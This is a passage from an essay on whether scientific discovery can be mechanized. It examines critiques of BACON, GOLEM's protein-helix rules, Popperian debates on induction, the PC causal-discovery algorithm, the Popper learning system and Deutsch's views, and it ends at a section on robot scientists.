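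BACON.4 received nine rows of sines for light passing from a vacuum into a vacuum, water or oil, and found that the ratio of the sines was constant for each pair of media. Its makers had told it to look at sines. Heeffer points out that nobody could have experimented with a vacuum in the early seventeenth century, when the law of refraction was found. Some of the supposed sines are greater than 1, so the numbers cannot be measurements. BACON.5 received the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle instead of the sine, but the ratio of those lengths is the sine.

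The table that scholars actually used for centuries was Ptolemy's, from the second century. These are its figures for light passing from air into water, in degrees, beside those that the sine law gives if the ratio is 1.33:

| Angle in air | Ptolemy's angle in water | Increase | Sine law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | | 7.5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 22.1 |
| 40 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 28.9 |
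| 50 | 35.0 | 6.0 | 35.2 |
| 60 | 40.5 | 5.5 | 40.6 |
| 70 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| 80 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 47.8 |

Each increase in Ptolemy's table is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before, which is too regular for raw measurements. Heeffer argues that Ptolemy followed a common practice among ancient astronomers of building tables from steadily shrinking steps. As a result, a simple formula fits all eight rows exactly: the angle in air times 0.825, minus 0.0025 times its square. A program looking for a pattern in these figures should find that formula and miss the sine law.

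Langley and his co-authors had argued that people missed the law of refraction for so long because they accepted a loose fit, which BACON could imitate with a generous limit on error. That explanation cannot be right for Ptolemy's table, because the wrong formula fits it exactly and a stricter limit would not rule it out. Kepler worked from a medieval version of the table by the scholar Witelo. He noticed that the steps between values shrank by equal amounts and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements, a judgment that depended on Kepler's own expectations of what measurements should look like.

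Kepler tried to find the law in 1604. He drew a ray entering a vessel of water and guessed that two lengths in the drawing would have the same ratio at every angle. He considered eleven such ratios and rejected them all, but he never tried the right one, which was also in his drawing. Heeffer later wrote a program that starts from Kepler's drawing and guess. With the added condition that the two lengths begin at the same point, it has only nine ratios to check, including the right one. So this step is easy to mechanize, but only because Kepler had already supplied the drawing and the idea of a constant ratio.

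The criticism is weaker for the planets. BACON.3 received nearly the same distances that Kepler used in 1618, with the largest difference for Saturn (9.539 in BACON.3, 9.510 in Kepler). Heeffer objects that the program received a measure of each planet's angular speed instead of its period, and that Kepler's book has no such table. This seems a small departure, since the period can be calculated from the speed.

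### Fourteen people and Kepler's numbers

Part of the group's evidence came from the experiment in which four of 14 people found Kepler's third law in two unlabelled columns of numbers. Yulin Qin and Simon reported it in 1990 in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, adding that a fifth participant came very close. Their recordings of what each person said during the attempt show that the participants searched mainly by trying one kind of function after another.

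The experiment is evidence against the idea that finding such a law takes a rare creative faculty. People of ordinary academic ability found it without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with astronomy, so finding it does not require Kepler's beliefs about the heavens. The experiment also shows that BACON's rules are not merely a programmer's invention, because people use similar ones unprompted. The sample is small, though, and ten of the 14 people did not find the law.

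The experiment does not show that Kepler worked this way. The participants knew that there was a law to find and that it related these two columns. They were not given the other columns Kepler might have considered. By his own account, Kepler had worked on Brahe's observations for 17 years when he first thought of the law in March 1618. He rejected it because of a calculation error and returned to it in May.

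Kepler already had the two variables, because he had long been looking for a relation between the planets' distances and periods. His difficulty seems to have been at least partly in finding the right kind of relation. He believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry, and he looked for proportions among the regular solids and in musical harmony that would agree with the observations. BACON's programmers gave it products and ratios to try, which were much more promising candidates.

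Heeffer concludes that Kepler worked in the opposite direction from BACON, starting with mathematical proportions and comparing them with observation. But Heeffer admits that nobody knows how Kepler arrived at the third law. The conclusion is plausible for most of Kepler's work, including the refraction study, but unproved for the third law, which matters most to the dispute.

### One mind or many

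Downes objected instead to what he called *cognitive individualism*. Simon's group treated discovery as something that happens inside a single mind and tried to reconstruct its steps from written records. Psychologists can learn something about a person's thinking by asking for a report during a task or immediately afterwards, and Kulkarni and Simon argued that a laboratory notebook is close to such a report. Downes answered that scientists write notebooks to keep track of results and procedures. The physicist Robert Millikan put remarks like "beautiful, publish this" beside his columns of figures, which tells us what he thought of the results but little about how he reached them. Many of the notes behind KEKADA were also written by Krebs's assistant Henseleit, not by Krebs.

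Downes also argues that a discovery can't be separated from its acceptance. He relies on the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who held that Mendel's work on inheritance became an important discovery only when biology had developed a place for it. This is true of its reputation, but it has little bearing on Mendel's reasoning, which was complete before anyone took an interest. If acceptance were part of discovery, no single person could discover anything, any more than a program could. Popper's claim was about how someone comes to have a conjecture, and a conjecture can be good even if everybody ignores it.

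In 1989 the Australian philosopher Peter Slezak used BACON to attack the "strong programme", a school of sociologists who held that social causes explain the content of scientific beliefs, both true and false. He argued that a computer program belongs to no society and has no interests to protect, yet BACON arrives at laws of physics. He considered this an experimental refutation of the school. The journal *Social Studies of Science* printed his paper with several replies. Brannigan defended the view that a discovery is a status that people confer. Harry Collins, another sociologist, argued that society enters BACON's work through the people who prepare its data and interpret its output.

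The dispute again depends on the table of data BACON was given. If its programmers had given it raw observations, Slezak would have had a strong case, because no social cause could then have guided it to Boyle's law. But they gave it columns that physicists had learned to regard as relevant. Slezak can still say that, once the columns are fixed, the law follows whatever anyone's interests are. That is a reasonable objection to a sociologist who thinks that social causes settle everything, but it falls well short of a refutation.

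Downes concludes that Simon's work belongs to what the philosopher Clark Glymour called "android epistemology", the study of how machines should reason when they need not reason as people do. Glymour chose this project openly, while Downes thinks Simon ended up in it because his account of human discovery failed. Heeffer similarly compares the group's programs to chess programs, which beat the world champion by searching many moves ahead and explain little about how champions think. This is a serious criticism of the group's psychology, but it does not support Popper's no-procedure claim, which covers any mechanical procedure, whether or not people follow it. Downes adds that we should choose between Simon's methods and Glymour's by seeing which machines produce better new science.

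### The symposium of 1992

The first issue of *International Studies in the Philosophy of Science* for 1992 was largely a debate about Simon. It opened with a paper restating his case that discovery is problem solving. About a dozen short comments followed, including ones by Joseph Agassi, Donald Gillies, Mary Hesse and William Newton-Smith, and Simon wrote a reply. Agassi, a former student of Popper's, put his conclusion in his title, *Heuristic computer-assisted, not computerized* (1992). On this view, a computer may help a scientist search but cannot take over the search. Roberto Cordeschi wrote about representation and meaning, which Chalmers and his co-authors also discussed that year.

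One contributor, most likely Gillies (1992) in *Comments on 'scientific discovery as problem solving' by Herbert A. Simon*, thanks Popper, then 89, for a discussion that greatly helped in preparing the comments. Gillies had taken his doctorate at the London School of Economics, where Popper had taught, and worked in London. The comment cites only two works, the group's 1987 book and a 1961 essay by the historian Thomas Kuhn on measurement in physics. Kuhn argued that scientists seldom get from measurements to a law, because they usually need at least the outline of a theory before they know what is worth measuring. Against Simon, this suggests that BACON works in an unusual order, starting with the numbers and then finding the law. Popper had been making the same point as Kuhn since his lecture to the physics students in Vienna.

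Gillies's best-known objection is simpler. Alai reports from Gillies's 1996 book that the programs of Simon's group could simulate the discovery of known laws but had never found a new one or solved a practical problem. Alai adds that finding what is already known is not discovery at all. That is true in ordinary usage, but it is a weak argument, because a student who has never heard of Kepler and finds his law in two columns of figures has done the same thinking as someone who finds it first. For the no-procedure claim, it matters only that the conjecture was new to the program.

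Novelty matters for the reason that Simon's group had conceded in 1981, that makers who know the answer may have built it in. They can do this without intending to, by adding a rule that happens to help or leaving out a column that would have confused the program. Heeffer's objection to BACON.1's table for Kepler's law shows how easily this can happen. Kepler's law fits the three planets in the table, but so does the formula

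P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5.

BACON.1 found Kepler's law but could not have found this formula, because its makers had given it rules for products and ratios. Heeffer calls the result "very suspicious". The example is a little unfair, since a formula with three adjustable constants can fit any three points. At a distance of 16 the formula gives a period of 69, where Kepler's law gives 64, so data from one more planet would have been enough to tell them apart. But the makers did choose both the rules and the planets, and nobody can be sure how much their knowledge of the answer affected those choices, a doubt that would not arise if the program found a law nobody knew.

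Alai thinks that the group devised a different mechanism for each discovery, and that finding new laws this way would therefore take an endless supply of them. This seems unfair to BACON.1, which used four rules to find laws about planets, gases, falling bodies and electric currents. The criticism fits the later versions better, since they needed additional rules for common divisors, symmetry and conserved quantities.

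In his reply, Simon drew on the experiment with Qin, on KEKADA, on a psychological study of insight by Craig Kaplan, and on work with Wei-Min Shen about theories that contain theoretical terms. These are relevant to the charge that the programs resemble nothing people do. In none of them did a program find a law unknown to science, which is what Gillies wanted. Gillies thought that programs of another kind, which learn general rules from examples, had already found such laws.

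### Laws without theories

Even if a program found a new law with BACON's methods, Alai, writing in 2004, would still say that it had missed the more important kind of discovery. He distinguishes a regularity in the data, a mathematical formula that organizes regularities, and a model of the underlying mechanism, such as the kinetic theory, in which a gas consists of moving particles. Max Planck's work on the radiation of hot bodies shows the difference. Planck first combined two formulas, one that worked at high frequencies and one that worked at low frequencies. At that stage, the crucial term in the new formula had no physical meaning for him. The idea that energy comes in separate packets came later.

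In Alai's view, BACON.4's invented properties do not amount to a theory. When the program assigns a wire a conductance, it names whatever makes the currents differ without explaining what that is. Alai compares this with the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "virtus dormitiva", a power of causing sleep. The comparison goes too far, because the conductance that BACON computes with one battery predicts the currents from another, whereas the doctor's explanation predicts nothing further. Alai's objection is stronger for BACON.4's atomic weights, since only someone who already believes in atoms can read the numbers that way.

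Langley and Zytkow had an answer to this before Alai wrote. They distinguished empirical discovery, which yields laws that summarize data, such as the ideal gas law and Kepler's laws, from the formation of theories that explain those laws, such as the atomic and kinetic theories. They said that they would deal with the first. Kepler's third law had no accepted explanation until Newton derived it from gravitation, so if a discovery requires an explanation, Kepler did not discover that law either.

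The group used some theory when it built the idea of conservation into the search for Black's law. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon describe an approach that also relies on the distinction between quantities that add up when two bodies are combined, such as mass, and those that do not, such as temperature. But a program of this kind uses theory to find the law, while Alai wants a program that starts with the law and finds the theory.

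A regularity without an explanation is also risky. Heeffer cites as a warning the Titius–Bode law of the eighteenth century, which gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It gives 0.7 for Venus and 1.6 for Mars, and the true figures are 0.72 and 1.52. It holds roughly as far as Uranus, if the dwarf planet Ceres fills the gap after Mars, but it gives 38.8 for Neptune, whose true distance is about 30. A program looking for patterns in the first seven planets could reasonably have proposed the law, as people did. Popper would not have objected, since the conjecture was bold and the discovery of Neptune refuted it.

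Alai applies the same standard to the programs that Gillies preferred. In 1991 one of them, GOLEM, produced rules for predicting the shape of parts of a protein, and Gillies called these rules new laws of nature. Alai replies that they are very narrow, fail in about a fifth of cases, and may record only correlations. He therefore finds that neither group of programs made a theoretical discovery. He does not conclude that discovery is irrational, because people may reason well in ways that no one has managed to write down as rules.

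### A program that picks its own variables

Alai put his hopes in PI, short for "processes of induction", which John Holland, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Thagard described in their 1986 book *Induction*. PI stores concepts linked by rules. When a problem makes one concept active, the linked concepts become active too, and links that help to solve problems grow stronger. Its standard example is the theory that sound is a wave, which the Roman architect Vitruvius discussed. It runs roughly as follows:

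1. The program has to explain why sound reflects.
2. The concept of reflection activates water waves and waves in a rope, which the program already knows to reflect.
3. The program generalizes that all waves reflect.
4. If sound were a wave, this would explain why it reflects, so the program proposes that sound is a wave.

The proposal then suggests what to measure. Anyone who thinks of sound as a wave has a reason to tabulate its frequency and wavelength, which nobody would otherwise have. In Alai's view, scientists generally use models to choose their variables. Even a vague idea that a gas consists of particles suggests that pressure and volume matter and smell does not. If he is right, a program that forms models by analogy could choose its own variables, whereas BACON's makers chose them for it.

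PI's route to sound waves is the most direct answer to Hempel among the programs of the period. Hempel had thought that no rule could get from Galileo's data on pumps to a sea of air, which is the same kind of step. But Alai admits that PI had discovered nothing new and had rediscovered less than BACON. PI's makers also gave it the facts that water waves and rope waves reflect, and used the word "reflect" for both what sound does in a valley and what a ripple does at the edge of a pond. Much of the insight lies in seeing that these are the same, so Chalmers and his co-authors could have objected to PI as they did to BACON.

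Giving the program more knowledge might help, but it would then have to work out which of that knowledge was relevant. The psychologists Chater and Pickering, answering a claim that computational models had explained scientific discovery, argue that such models succeed only with the parts of a process that do not draw on general knowledge. Vitruvius had to pick out the small relevant part of everything he knew about water, theatres and musical instruments. PI had a short list of facts, which its makers selected knowing the discovery it was meant to reproduce.

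## Learning programs and the quarrel over induction, 1991 to 2012

The programs that Gillies preferred to Simon's learn general rules from examples. His main evidence was GOLEM, which Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng wrote at the Turing Institute in Glasgow around 1990. It belongs to *inductive logic programming*, a branch of machine learning in which the examples, the background knowledge and the results are all statements of logic. Gillies thought GOLEM performed induction, which Popper had declared a myth, but Popper's followers disagreed.

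### How GOLEM found its rules

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Some stretches of the chain coil into a spiral called an alpha-helix. In 1991 biologists could easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the chain's shape required slow, expensive methods such as X-ray crystallography. GOLEM's task was to learn, from proteins whose shape was known, which positions in a chain belong to a helix.

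In Imperial College London's *Predicting protein secondary structure*, the program received positions in a helix as positive examples and positions outside one as negative examples. Background facts recorded the amino acid at each position, groups of up to nine neighbouring positions, and the chemical properties of each amino acid, such as size, charge and polarity. Other facts ranked the sizes and polarities, so that a rule could require one amino acid to be less polar than another.

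GOLEM starts with two positive examples, here protein positions known to be in a helix, and collects the background facts about each. Suppose the first position has leucine, followed by valine, and the second has isoleucine, followed by alanine. Leucine and isoleucine are large and hydrophobic (they avoid water), while valine and alanine are small and hydrophobic. The program drops every fact that holds for only one example and makes a rule from the rest: a position is in a helix if its amino acid is large and hydrophobic and the next is small and hydrophobic. It then counts the other positive examples the rule covers and the negative ones it wrongly covers. After trying many pairs, it keeps the best rule and adds a third example, which usually removes more conditions. When further examples no longer improve the rule, it sets aside the positions the rule covers and looks for another rule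 for the rest. Meta-DENDRAL had worked in the opposite direction, from the most general rule to more detailed ones.

Alai prints one of the resulting rules. It sets a condition for each of seven neighbouring positions and predicts that position B is in a helix if all seven hold. The last column of the table gives an invented stretch of chain that meets these conditions.

| Position | Condition on the amino acid | Example |
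|---|---|---|
| B − 2 | Not proline | Alanine |
| B − 1 | Neither aromatic nor proline | Glutamic acid |
| B | Large, not aromatic, not lysine | Leucine |
| B + 1 | Hydrophobic, not lysine | Isoleucine |
| B + 2 | Neither aromatic nor proline | Lysine |
| B + 3 | Neither aromatic nor proline, and either small or polar | Serine |
| B + 4 | Hydrophobic, not lysine | Leucine |

If the glutamic acid were a proline, the rule would make no prediction about B, although another of GOLEM's rules might. Chemists already knew that proline tends to break a helix. The program had not been given this fact, but four of the seven conditions exclude proline by name.

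Muggleton, Ross King and Michael Sternberg used only proteins that consist almost entirely of helices and irregular stretches, which makes the problem easier. They trained GOLEM on 12 proteins with 1,612 positions and tested its rules on four unrelated proteins with 416. They then ran GOLEM again with its first predictions as extra background facts, since a position between two helix positions is probably in the helix too. In *Using logic for protein structure prediction* (1992), they reported an accuracy of 81 per cent, with a margin of 2 points. On the same data, an earlier learning program had reached 73 per cent and a standard statistical method 72. The best published figure for this class of protein was 76 per cent, from a neural network.

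### New laws, or useful correlations?

Alai's three objections to calling such rules new laws of nature, as Gillies did, are not equally strong.

The rules are narrow, covering one feature of one class of protein. But many accepted results in biology and chemistry are just as narrow, including the rules for ketoandrostanes that Meta-DENDRAL's makers published in a chemical journal. A rule may be too narrow to be a law of nature without being a bad conjecture.

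The objection that the rules fail in about a fifth of cases is more serious, but the 81 per cent figure is the share of all positions, inside and outside helices, that the whole set of rules classified correctly. It does not measure how often any single rule fails. Still, if the rule in the table means that every position of this kind is in a helix, one exception refutes it. The natural way to save it is to read it as describing what usually happens. Popper accepted statistical laws, but a rule that usually holds, in proteins of a certain class, is a much weaker claim than Kepler's third law.

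Alai's suspicion that the rules may record only correlations seems the weakest of the three. In an alpha-helix, each amino acid is turned about 100 degrees from the one before it. The two positions that must be hydrophobic, B + 1 and B + 4, are therefore only 60 degrees apart, on the same side of the helix. B + 3, which must be small or polar, faces largely the other way. Helices often lie on the surface of a protein, with one side towards the oily interior and the other towards the surrounding water, so the pattern has a plausible physical cause. The correlation GOLEM found is no accident, though the program could not have stated its cause.

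GOLEM's results on drugs support the same conclusion. Trimethoprim is an antibiotic that blocks an enzyme bacteria need. Sternberg, Lewis and colleagues (1992), in *Modelling the structure and function of enzymes by machine learning*, gave the program data on how strongly variants of the drug act on the enzyme, along with background facts of chemistry. Its rules fitted better than standard regression. They also described the chemical properties of the site where the drug binds, and these broadly agreed with the enzyme's crystal structure. Alai's complaint that such programs only link known properties is true of the rules themselves, but the rules gave chemists good evidence about the binding site, which the data did not describe.

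The phrase "new laws of nature" overstates what GOLEM found, but the program did produce good new conjectures by a mechanical procedure, and they were easy to check and read. Gillies and Gillies (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy of Science from the 1990s to 2020*, asked whether conclusions drawn from programs of the 1990s still hold for the far more powerful ones that followed. Neural networks now predict protein shapes far better than GOLEM's rules did, but unlike GOLEM, they don't produce a list of conditions that a biologist can read.

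### Whether induction is a myth

Popper wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that induction, meaning inference based on many observations, is a myth and does not occur in psychology, ordinary life or science. In *Popper and computer induction*, Gillies (2001) recalls being a student at a 1967 lecture where Popper repeated this and added that those who claim there is induction "do not know what they are talking about". Gillies was completely convinced, and stayed so for many years.

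Machine learning changed Gillies's mind, and he set out the argument at length in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996). Giza summarises its historical part in *Maszyny a metoda naukowa* ("Machines and scientific method"). Gillies examined past discoveries and concluded that scientists had hardly ever used the mechanical induction that Francis Bacon defended in 1620, so Popper's description was roughly accurate for most of history. Learning programs then made Bacon's method practical, and Gillies expected them to change how scientists work. He rejected Popper's dictum that induction, or inference based on many observations, is a myth. He argued that GOLEM makes such inferences in science, applying fixed rules to many observations and some background knowledge to reach general statements that go beyond the observations.

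Gillies wrote his 2001 article in reply to John Allen, a biologist at Lund University, who had argued in the journal *BioEssays* that "There is no induction machine" and that looking for one wastes resources. The human genome had just become available, and many biologists hoped that computers would extract knowledge from the mass of new data. Allen restated his position in an abstract that appeared alongside ones by Mann and another biologist in *Data Mining and Fishing Trips in the Empirical Sciences*. He accused his opponents of believing that data can yield secure knowledge without fallible guesswork, and predicted that making hypotheses would remain indispensable.

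Both men could be right, because they were denying different things. Allen denied that there is a secure route from data to understanding that bypasses hypotheses. GOLEM does not provide one, since every rule it prints is a fallible hypothesis. But Allen went from claiming that science needs hypotheses to suggesting that computers cannot supply them, and GOLEM is a good counterexample to that suggestion. Mann was more cautious. He thought that some of the algorithms for analysing genomes had undoubtedly succeeded, and that the task was to examine those successes in the light of Popper's objections.

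The chemist Douglas Kell thought that practice had already settled the matter. In a *BioEssays* commentary (Kell 2004), he and Stephen Oliver described science as a repeating cycle between ideas and data, in which the step from data to ideas is not simply the reverse of the step from ideas to data. In his abstract beside Mann's and Allen's, Kell added that modern biology is rich in data and poor in hypotheses, which makes the step from data to ideas the more important one for now. He conceded that this step is logically insecure. A follower of Popper would accept all of this but object to Kell calling the step "inductive".

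### The guess behind the rule

Miller gave the fullest reply to Gillies from Popper's side in the two parts of *Machine Guessing*. He calls learning machines impressive engineering but "devoid of methodological significance". He starts from the convention that "inferences are constrained by rules, and guesses are not", then argues that nobody can follow induction as one follows the rules of multiplication. There are any number of ways to generalize from a set of experiences, and they give different results, so "induction" is a label for many unrelated acts of generalization.

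Inductive logic programming illustrates his point. GOLEM generalizes from pairs of examples by dropping what they do not share. Aleph, a later program, instead makes a broad rule more specific. *Automated identification of protein-ligand interaction features using Inductive Logic Programming* explains that Aleph can start with "all sites are hexose-binding sites" (hexoses are sugars such as glucose) and keep adding whichever condition most improves the score. The two programs may reach different rules from the same examples, and the data do not determine which program to use.

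Miller adds a more precise argument about what would make a generalization a valid inference. An animal that eats a red berry and falls ill cannot validly conclude that all red berries are poisonous, because the illness might be due to the berry's size, the season or something else. But if it already knows that colour alone determines whether a berry is poisonous, one poisonous red berry is enough to deduce the conclusion. All the general knowledge is in that extra premise, which is a guess because it could not have come from the berry. Experience supplies only the fact that this berry was red and poisonous.

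GOLEM needs a similar premise, that some short combination of properties such as size and polarity, within a few positions, determines whether an amino acid is in a helix. Its makers guessed that this was roughly true, and Miller regards any such rule for generating conjectures as a guess too. On his account, the success of GOLEM's rules corroborates the guess about the procedure but does not support induction as a form of inference. Miller sums up both parts of his paper in *Machine guessing I* by saying that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction or on the role of logic in science.

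The reply is right about justification, and philosophers who do not share Miller's commitment to Popper also support it. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything, and criticises the widespread belief that it is free of theory.

But the reply moves the guess from the rule to the search. The makers guessed that a certain kind of search through certain properties would find something of value, and the program then found a rule nobody had guessed, that an amino acid three places along must be small or polar. If the same search also works on drugs, the guess behind it becomes more general and contributes less to each discovery. A guess remains, so the no-derivation claim survives. But Miller's stronger claim, that no procedure generates conjectures, holds only if he refuses to call such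 rules conjectures, even though biologists would have been pleased to think of them themselves.

Learning machines do have some significance for method. If conjectured procedures are open to criticism like any other conjecture, then the difference between 81 and 73 per cent on the same proteins is the kind of evidence that can be used to criticise them. Gillies (2009), in *Problem-solving and the problem of induction*, seems to approach this position from the other side. He treats computer induction as a criticism of Popper's solution, finds that it raises a new problem, and suggests tackling it by applying Otto Neurath's principle to methods. Neurath had compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. If people can repair methods this way, trusting some while they test others, then no method needs a foundation, a conclusion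 Miller could accept without giving up anything he cares about.

Hartmann (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications*, questions whether successful software can settle philosophical disputes. Gillies had also drawn conclusions about probability from *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Hartmann answers that people on either side of the dispute can use these networks, and compares them to quantum mechanics, whose success does not prove the interpretation its founders held. The comparison is fair for probability, where both sides agree that the tool works, but less fair for induction. Popper denied that induction exists, so an example of it would refute him, and the two sides disagree about whether GOLEM is one.

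### From correlations to causes

Miller's extra premise is unusually explicit in programs that look for causes in statistical data. The best known, the *PC algorithm*, takes a table of variables and is designed to identify which of them cause which. It is named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published the theory behind it with Richard Scheines in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993).

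Suppose someone has recorded whether each of 400 plants had a fungus (X), whether it suffered drought (Y), and whether it wilted (Z).

| Fungus (X) | Drought (Y) | Plants | Wilted (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| No | No | 100 | 0 |

The algorithm knows nothing about plants and works only from the counts:

1. It begins by linking every pair of variables.
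2. It tests X against Y. Half of the plants with fungus had drought, and so did half of those without. The two are independent, so it removes the link between them.
3. It tests X against Z. All the plants with fungus wilted, but only half of the others did. The connection does not disappear when Y is held fixed, because among plants without drought, all those with fungus wilted and none of the rest did. The link stays, and the link between Y and Z stays for the same reason.
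4. It now has X linked to Z and Z linked to Y, and has to decide which way the arrows point. If X caused Z and Z caused Y, then X and Y would be associated, and the same is true if the chain ran the other way or if Z caused both. Since X and Y are independent, only one arrangement is left, in which X and Y both cause Z.

So the algorithm concludes that fungus and drought cause wilting, without an experiment or any information about which came first. But if X and Y were associated and became independent once Z was held fixed, the other three arrangements would fit the data equally well, and the algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrows.

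Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the algorithm is reliable under certain conditions. As the data grow, the probability that it gives the right answer approaches certainty, provided that:

- once a variable's direct causes are held fixed, it is independent of everything that it does not itself affect (the *causal Markov condition*);
- no independence in the data comes from causes that happen to cancel exactly (*faithfulness*);
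- nobody has left out a common cause of two of the measured variables;
- the causes do not run in a circle.

Each of these can be false. A contraceptive pill might cause blood clots directly but also prevent some by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. If the two effects cancelled out, the pill and the clots would look unrelated, and the algorithm would remove a real causal link. Omitted causes are a more common problem. If poor soil encourages both fungus and wilting, and hot winds bring both drought and wilting, the data can show the same pattern of dependence as in the example even though neither fungus nor drought harms the plants.

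This algorithm comes closer than any of the earlier programs to a general recipe for discovery. Its assumptions are the same for medicine, botany and economics, whereas DENDRAL's applied only to molecules, and they are stated exactly, with proofs of what follows from them. But the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. The algorithm combines a premise about how causes in general behave with the data to reach conclusions about particular causes, as Miller's animal did with its berry. Somebody still has to choose the three columns.

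In "Are There Algorithms That Discover Causal Structure?" (1999), the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that claims to have a rigorous method of inferring causes from associations were premature at best, partly because the theorems have no implications for samples of realistic size. Step 2 above depends on judging that X and Y are exactly independent. If drought had affected 52 per cent of the plants with fungus and 48 per cent of the others, with 200 plants in each group, nobody could tell the difference from chance, yet such a weak link is enough to undermine the reasoning in step 4. More data would reveal this link but could still miss a weaker one. Like Gold's proof for enumeration, the proof guarantees eventual success but does not fix a point at which anyone may stop. Freedman and Humphreys also thought that the examples meant to illustrate the algorithms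 were evidence of failure.

Hartmann agreed in 2004 that these methods had many problems and that scientists had not gained much causal knowledge from them. He contrasted them with Gillies's proposal, which is to start with a network that experts draw from their causal knowledge, test the independences it implies, and revise it when a test fails. This is closer to Popper, but Hartmann pointed out that it works only where reliable causal knowledge already exists and the variables are few.

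A year later, Karen Sachs and colleagues published a more encouraging result in *Science*. They measured 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells, and a related algorithm reconstructed most of the known influences among them. It also predicted an unfamiliar one, which they confirmed by experiment. A general method had produced a good new causal conjecture. But they had used chemicals to stimulate or block particular molecules, so their data included the results of experiments. This made it much easier for them than for Spirtes and his colleagues to tell causes from associations, which is the hardest part of the problem when there are only observations to work from.

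### A program named Popper

In 2021 the computer scientists Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published an inductive logic programming system called Popper. Its method, *learning from failures*, is to generate a hypothesis, test it on the examples, and rule out other hypotheses based on how it failed.

Suppose the program has to learn what "grandparent" means. Its only background facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and that Bob is Carl's parent. The positive example is that Ann is Carl's grandparent, and the negative example is that Ann is not Bob's grandparent. The program tries short rules first.

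Its first hypothesis might be that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of anyone. This correctly makes Ann a grandparent of Carl, but it also makes her a grandparent of Bob, so it is too general. Every more general rule must make the same mistake, so the program discards all of them without testing them. It might next try the rule that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of B. This doesn't make Ann a grandparent of Carl, so it is too specific. Adding conditions can only make it cover less, so the program discards every rule that adds conditions to this one. It soon reaches the hypothesis that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of someone who is a parent of B, which fits both examples.

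The method resembles Gold's identification by enumeration, except that one failure can remove thousands of entries from the list. If the hypothesis space contains a rule that fits all the examples, the program will find one that is as short as possible. In tests on simple games, robot strategies and list operations, Cropper and Morel found that these deductions from failure drastically improved learning, and that the program could be faster and more accurate than existing systems.

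The program's name is only partly apt. Discarding the generalizations of a refuted rule follows Popper's logic, since a black swan that refutes "all swans are white" also refutes "all birds are white". But discarding the specializations of a rule that covers too little has no equivalent in Popper's logic, because such a rule is not false. "Every parent of a parent is a grandparent" would still be true if there were other ways to be a grandparent. The program rejects a rule like that because its makers require a solution to be a complete definition, not because the rule has been refuted.

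The first version also needed every example to be correct, because one wrong example could eliminate the right rule. In 2024 Cropper and three colleagues published a version that tolerates errors by weighing the number of mistakes a set of rules makes against its length. Other versions build large solutions out of small ones. In 2023 Cropper and Céline Hocquette reported that this sometimes cut the learning time from over an hour to a few seconds, and a 2024 version learned rules with more than a hundred conditions. These results come from benchmark problems, so they show how fast the search has become but not whether it finds anything scientists want to know. The user still chooses the vocabulary, and without "parent" the program could not express any of the rules above.

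### Deutsch's missing program

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing and an admirer of Popper, rejects both Gillies's conclusion and the usual Popperian suspicion of machines. He argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*, that the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object as accurately as one likes, given enough time and memory. He concluded that because the brain is a physical object and has new ideas, some program can have them too. On his argument, anyone who denies this must hold that brains do something outside the known laws of physics.

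Deutsch is just as sure that the program does not work by induction. One of his examples is the calendar. For decades he saw thousands of dates whose years began with 19, and then they began with 20. He was not surprised, because he had an explanation of how calendars work, and it predicted something that nobody alive had ever experienced. A machine that extrapolated from repetition would have been wrong. It could do better with the right hypothesis space, but the example is about where that space would come from. He concludes that nobody will build a creative program by adding data and computing power to present methods, because that would take a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, which does not yet exist.

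The two halves of his position are not equally secure. The argument from physics, if sound, shows that a creative program is possible, even if no one has found it. That would refute the strongest form of the claim that there is no procedure for discovery, without any evidence from GOLEM or BACON. However, the program might be an atom-by-atom simulation of Einstein, which could hardly be called a method. The second half depends on his claim that present methods lack the essential ingredient, and a sufficiently impressive discovery by a program built with those methods would count against it.

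Deutsch has since named such a case. In September 2025, speaking by video in a public conversation in Berlin with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said that people credit Einstein with relativity partly because they know what problem he had and why he chose to work on it. Altman asked whether he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose them. Deutsch said he would. This test is stricter than Gillies's, since GOLEM's rules were new but the problem came from King and Sternberg.

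## Robot scientists and equation search: claims to new results, 2004 to 2026

Ross King, who had helped apply GOLEM to proteins, next set out to build a machine that would also do the laboratory work. His group at Aberystwyth in Wales called it a *robot scientist*. It forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, runs them with a laboratory robot, interprets the results and starts again. The one precedent came in 1990, when Jan Zytkow, who wrote FAHRENHEIT, and his colleagues connected a discovery program to laboratory instruments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls this the first time an AI system had directly controlled such equipment.

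King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, cite Popper's book for the widely accepted view they are disputing, that hypotheses come from expertise and imagination and are tested by deduction. Their machine also tests hypotheses by deduction, but it forms them by abduction instead of imagination.

### Which gene makes which enzyme

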